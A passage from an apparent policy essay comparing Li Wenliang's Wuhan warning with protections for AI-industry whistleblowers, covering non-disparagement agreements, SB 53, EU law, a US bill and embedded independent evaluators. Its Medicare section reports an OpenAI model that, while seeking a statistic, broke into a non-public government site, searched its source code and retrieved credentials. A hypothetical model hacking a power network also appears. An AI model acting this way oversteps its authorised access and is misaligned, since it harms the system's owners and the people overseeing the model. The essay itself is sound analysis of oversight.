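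The letter does not mention Li, but it contains most of the reconstructed argument. It says that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Employees could disclose the risks, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it deals with illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

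They made four requests of the companies.

| Request | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic had begun dropping such terms before or around the time of the letter |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI pointed to an anonymous staff hotline, which it had opened in April 2024 |
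| A culture in which staff may raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets | OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and later published a policy against retaliation |
| No retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed | No company appears to have agreed |

Google did not respond to requests for comment. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, and five senators wrote to Altman. The regulator has not announced any action. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, though AIWI gives both April and October.

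These changes were voluntary. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which noted that OpenAI's promises left other AI companies free to propose equally broad terms. As of January 2026, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers still had not publicly assured staff that their agreements allow them to blow the whistle on safety. Lawmakers have since taken up the problem.

### What insiders know

In Wuhan, insiders saw the danger first. The Institute for Law & AI argues that insiders will often be the first to see the dangers of AI too, because the people who helped create a model may be the only ones able to identify its risks.

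How far ahead of outsiders insiders are depends on what they are warning about. Li passed on a laboratory result, which other laboratories could check, and scientists identified the virus eight days later. Kokotajlo's warning was a forecast. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He wrote that he had not signed because he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, but that he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". The gravest risk in the letter, human extinction, is one that outsiders can also assess, and the letter's three endorsers were outsiders.

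However, forecasts rest partly on facts that only insiders know, such as a test result or a safety project that the company quietly dropped. Kokotajlo's uncertainty is also a good reason not to sign a lifelong promise, because nobody can know in advance what they will need to say. Some AI dangers are also now closer to laboratory results. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated its Astra model as reaching a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. If a company hid such a rating, an employee who had seen it would be in much the same position as Ai Fen.

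Warnings about AI also take longer to confirm or refute than Li's did. Within three weeks of Li's message, Zhong Nanshan announced that the virus was spreading between people. Experts have argued for years about whether AI could escape human control, and conclusive proof might come only with the disaster itself. Li's vindication is therefore weak evidence that AI insiders are right. But the long dispute is a reason to protect them early, because a rule that protected only people who had been proved right would come too late for almost all of them.

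### Companies that give warnings themselves

Wuhan's officials played down the danger of the virus, whereas AI companies often publicise the dangers of AI. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. Companies that wanted silence about AI's dangers would not have signed the letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets of such attacks.

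But that letter was about what attackers might do, and a company can issue such a warning without admitting any fault. The company may even gain, because warning that AI is powerful also advertises it. Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying, before their share sales, to persuade Wall Street that their businesses are sound and governments that their models are not unacceptably risky. News of a company's own failed safety test or broken promise, however, would hurt it with both. OpenAI did disclose Astra's rating, but while announcing how it would release the model. So companies probably do gain by staying silent about their own failures, but not about the dangers of AI in general.

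### The police and the contract

Comparing Kokotajlo and other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter with Li can make Li's position look safer than it was. The state could detain Li, whereas Kokotajlo faced a large financial loss and was free to refuse the agreement. Kokotajlo kept his right to speak and, after Altman's reversal, his equity. Other signatories have also done well. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders testified before the US Senate and now works at Anthropic.

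Yet in some ways the contract silenced people more completely than the police did. The police told Li to stop making untrue statements, and four weeks later he published their letter without further punishment. OpenAI's former employees had promised never to criticise the company, even truthfully, and the terms stayed secret for about seven years. Wuhan's police announcement frightened doctors because national television carried it, whereas OpenAI privately made the same threat to each person who left and didn't need to make an example of anyone. The claim that punishing one person silences many therefore fits Wuhan better than OpenAI.

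Many AI insiders speak out, but a lot of them do so anonymously. The source is anonymous in 16 of the 22 cases AIWI has collected from AI and technology companies. Six of the 13 people behind the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They were evidently afraid of something, but this doesn't show how many others stayed silent, or whether those people knew of anything dangerous.

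The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the public learns late. The public did learn seven years late that the agreements existed, but nobody has shown that the agreements hid a particular danger posed by AI. There is also no AI equivalent of the people who caught the virus in January 2020 while officials said nothing.

How the dispute ended partly supports Drexel and Kelley. Altman backed down a day after a news report, while in China censors deleted the hashtags about Li and the police letter remained in force for 11 weeks. But a free press had not found the agreements in seven years, because the people who could have told reporters about them had promised not to.

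### False alarms

Li mistakenly identified the disease as SARS, but it was dangerous, so his case suggests that a warning can deserve protection even if part of it is false. But people remember him because the danger was real. Doctors who forward a mistaken laboratory report in an ordinary winter don't become famous, and they may be far more common. If AI insiders' warnings turn out to be like the pneumonia cases in the Anhui pilot, most will be false alarms, and some will delay a useful product or cause a needless scare.

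The best answer is to treat protecting the person who gives a warning as separate from acting on the warning. A law can bar employers from punishing someone who had reasonable grounds for concern, while leaving regulators free to decide that the concern was mistaken. Li would meet that standard because he based his warning on a laboratory report.

The response can also be in proportion to the evidence. If the warning is wrong, wearing a mask for a week does little harm, but closing a city does a great deal. For AI, a mild response might be to repeat a test or bring in an outside evaluator, and a drastic one to withdraw a model. The "Right to Warn" signatories allowed for such checks by accepting that employees should use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, before going public. Someone would still have to pay for enough people to check the warnings, or the checkers could be overloaded,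 as China's laboratories were in 2013.

### Warnings that could help attackers

Unlike Li's message, some warnings about AI could help attackers. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods. If an employee leaked the details as Li's classmate leaked his message, attackers could use them before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Replacement is slow, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies had expected to need several more years to replace their own systems.

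Secrecy is not always necessary. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. The company noted that neither attack affected any system in use.

People can often give a warning without revealing dangerous details. In December the companies announced that the weaknesses exist and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. People can act on that advice without knowing how the attacks work, just as people in Wuhan could wear masks before anyone had published the virus's genetic sequence.

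The companies' reassurance that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" is harder to judge, because most people have no way to check it. Wuhan's health commission also asked people to trust a reassurance when it announced that it had found no clear human-to-human transmission. The companies have been much more open than the commission, since they disclosed the danger and recommended precautions. But if one of their employees thought the threat was more urgent than the statement suggests, publishing the evidence could cause the attacks the employee feared, while keeping quiet could leave people unprepared. The employee would need someone outside the company who could examine the evidence in private and had the power to act on it, and a right to speak in public would not help much.

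## The channels open to AI workers by late 2026

None of the main whistleblower laws that apply to AI would clearly protect someone who did what Li did, because they protect people who report to a manager or an official, and Li wrote to old classmates. They also deal much more with how an employer treats the whistleblower than with what happens to the warning.

An invented case can test these channels. Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California makes models run faster and has no safety duties. The engineer sees an internal report of a test in which an unreleased model broke into a copy of a power company's network with no human help. The engineer believes the report but misreads it, thinking the model succeeded every time rather than in 3 of 20 attempts. That evening the engineer forwards the report to a private chat with former colleagues, most of whom now work at other AI companies,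 and suggests they check their own models.

### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is in force. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), shows that senators introduced it on 15 May 2025 and referred it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. A tracking page, wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to back the bill.

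| Law | Does it cover this engineer? | Who may receive the warning? | Must anyone act on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, on dangers | Probably not | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Large companies must report back on internal warnings; the Attorney General has no clear duty |
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, for a suspected breach of the law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The Attorney General refers hotline calls to other agencies for possible investigation |
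| EU directive | Yes, for a suspected breach of the AI Act, if EU law applies to the job | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public | National authorities must follow up |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Government officials or the company | The company need only refrain from retaliation |

Former colleagues at other companies are not on any of these lists of recipients.

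Whether SB 53 protects the engineer depends first on the engineer's job. FindLaw's text of the statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition quite narrow, while the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls it unclear. Theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, so a court that reads the definition broadly might include everyone who works on information security, while one that reads it narrowly might include only part of the safety team. Either reading probably excludes engineers who make models run faster, as well as contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers.

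The danger must also be very large. SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The engineer's test result might qualify because the model acted alone, but the same attack would not qualify if a human had directed it, however many people it threatened. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would also fall short, and worries that employees who cannot calculate the harm will keep quiet.

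The engineer's mistake about the success rate matters least, because a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals such a danger. An honest and reasonable misreading would not remove the protection. Wuhan's police, by contrast, treated the error in Li's message as the offence. But the anonymous internal channel that large developers must offer covered employees requires only good faith, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use that channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

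The engineer has another way to report. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government, and this includes violations of SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and prohibits them from making materially false statements about those risks. If the company had told the public that its models could not carry out such attacks, the engineer could report the false statement. But the engineer would need to know what the company has promised, and would have to report a broken promise instead of a danger.

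SB 53 does more than most whistleblower laws to make a company respond to reports. A large developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports and responses with its directors quarterly. Zhang Jixian, who got no feedback on her reports in Wuhan, would have benefited from such a rule. Duties outside the company are weaker. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

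An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to the text published by FindLaw, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge considering a temporary order must also weigh the chilling effect on other employees, which was probably the greater harm in Wuhan. The fine is a much weaker deterrent, at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

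The EU directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and, as LawAI notes, family members, which matters in an industry where spouses often both work. A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if earlier reports led to no action or the danger to the public is imminent. In late November 2025 the EU also launched an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act to the regulator. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes the tool as anonymous and confidential, and as meeting most of the needs set out in the "Right to Warn" letter, though its effectiveness is still unknown.

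However, the directive protects reports of breaches, so the engineer would again need to argue that the company had broken a rule. A message to a private chat is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. Someone in California could send a tip to Brussels, but EU law would probably be little help if a Californian employer then fired them.

The American bill would fill the largest gap in SB 53 by protecting current and former employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, without requiring a threshold of 50 deaths. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, test it on a case much like the engineer's, in which a company finds that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results. They doubted that an employee who confidentially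 told the government could challenge a dismissal under the law at the time. The bill would give that employee a claim that no contract could waive. AIWI adds that the employee could go to federal court instead of forced arbitration and, if successful, could receive double back pay.

But the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups, so it is unlikely to protect a message to former colleagues. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit because a broader law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. That concern is reasonable here, since some of the people in the engineer's chat work for competitors. Li's classmates were doctors who could respond to his warning by putting on masks, while the engineer's friends could test their own models but could also learn how a rival had trained a model to break into networks. A law that protected the engineer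 would need to distinguish the warning from the technical details, which none of these measures does.

### What companies promise their staff

Most of the engineer's colleagues would probably start with the company's own channels. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, though Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish it. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. But AIWI found that the policy's protections may not be legally binding, and that it does not clearly separate the people who handle reports from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. An engineer might therefore be reporting a problem to the people who caused it.

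AIWI also cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The index gives companies up to 10 points for stating that their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety warnings. Anthropic scored 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had given staff no such assurance.

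The scores are weak evidence about the position of staff at the Chinese companies, because these companies may have internal channels that outsiders cannot see. But an engineer at one of them who forwarded the test result could not cite any published promise from the employer.

### When companies must report

If the company itself had to report, the engineer would not have to decide whether to do so. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

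The engineer's test result would not trigger this duty. The duty covers only incidents that have caused actual harm, except when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. That exception leaves out tests designed to provoke such deception. Large developers send the office quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, so the result might eventually appear in one. Otherwise, SB 53 relies on employees to report dangers that the company may keep quiet about.

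### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. OpenAI eventually sent a warning, and nobody had punished an employee for speaking, so the case shows that a warning can be delayed for months even without retaliation.

The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of Medicare's statistics service and went through its source code looking for the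 answer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. The company also reviewed how its models had used three other Australian government sites, where the results were less serious.

Most of the dates below come from emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The information about the contact with the Signals Directorate and the first call to OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises reporting by The Guardian.

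| Date (Australian time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare site (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
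| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the activity for the first eight weeks, so no whistleblower could have helped. The company needed better monitoring, and it says its current systems would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once.

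OpenAI chose to wait for the next four weeks. It said it wanted to finish investigating and give Australia a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). That is a respectable reason to wait, and it resembles the complaint that Li passed on material before experts had reached a diagnosis, but the warning was still inaccurate when it came. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), then said publicly less than three weeks later that the model had retrieved some. An early, rough notice would have served Australia better, and OpenAI now agrees that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon,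 appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

The last delay was inside the Australian government, where the warning took nine days to get from the inbox to the Prime Minister's office. In Wuhan, the city notified Beijing four days after Zhang's first report. The comparison is unfair in one way, since a breached statistics site was far less urgent than an epidemic. But although nobody in Canberra had a motive to suppress the email, it was still delayed because it went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

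American law would have done little to speed this up. The theft of statistics fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach to California as a critical safety incident. For the same reason, SB 53's rule on dangers would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who told the Australians about it in August.

On 10 November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government quickly of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but said that other cases might be more serious. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of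 an official review, including one suggesting that it be a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm. The legislation is due in 2027. The review asks officials only to consider deadlines for disclosing cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets neither a rule nor a start date.

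The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to test models and investigate incidents would come from. China's laboratories had a similar shortage of qualified people in 2013.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could instead study the evidence in private and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026) notes that Anthropic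 cannot veto their reports. However, it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR discloses at the start that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

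METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to say that the company had cut evidence and to describe in general terms what was missing. OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, forbade people to reveal that the agreements existed. But METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Outside experts cannot see this evidence, even though they are most useful when evidence is ambiguous.

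Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about the revocable authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Even so, an evaluator who can publish an unwelcome conclusion gives the public something that Anthropic's own reports cannot.

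Such an evaluator might also find the engineer's test report without anyone leaking it, and would be more likely to notice that the model had succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts. If the evaluator missed this, the engineer could point it out in private. But SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely report to, and LawAI notes that the law does not protect evaluators from retaliation either. Both the engineer and the evaluator would have to rely on the company's own promises for protection.
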